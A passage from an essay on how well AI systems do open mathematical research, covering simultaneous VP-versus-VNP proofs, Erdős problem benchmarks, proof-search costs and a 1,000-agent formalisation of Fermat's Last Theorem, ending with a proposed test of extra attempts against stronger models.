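Two weeks later, Anthropic and then, on the same day, OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This means that the permanent, a function of a grid of numbers, can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although the similar-looking determinant can. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic's proof gives a stronger estimate than OpenAI's of how many operations the permanent needs. Like other simultaneous discoveries, this is evidence only that very able solvers can replace one another.

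*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, provides the clearest comparison of different models. It gave five models the same 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. A fixed budget lets a cheaper model make up for lower ability with more attempts, but that was not enough here. Still, two successes are too few to rule out that any one of the other models is as good as GPT-6 Astra, since an equally good model would score zero about 13% of the time.

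There is also some evidence that the extra cost of using a weaker method grows as problems get harder. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026), the most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it by computer, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. Extra work could thus replace a better method, though the amount needed seems to have grown with difficulty. The better agent had already solved all nine problems, so this comparison can't show how often the basic agent would fail regardless of how much extra work it did.

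Large teams have a clearer record on work that people already know how to divide. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two projects to write a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The first took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The second took 1,000 agents running a newer model, with no researcher, 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time.

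The larger team doesn't explain the whole gain. The agents in the second project also had different tools, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the first. They wrote only a third as much text in total. Adding agents spreads the writing over more of them but doesn't explain the drop in the total, so the better model, the tools or the head start must have mattered a lot. Coordination was also hard in early attempts at the first project, when the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively.

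Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that adding agents usually lets a team solve many problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones. In his reading of the experiments, that second gain soon shrinks or stops. He acknowledges that the data are sparse. Navier–Stokes may be an exception.

None of these accounts separates the effect of a stronger model from the effect of more parallel attempts on the same hard theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing used. A proper test would be to take theorems that a new model has just proved, give its predecessor ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many attempts at them, and use a proof checker to count how many the older model proves at each level.
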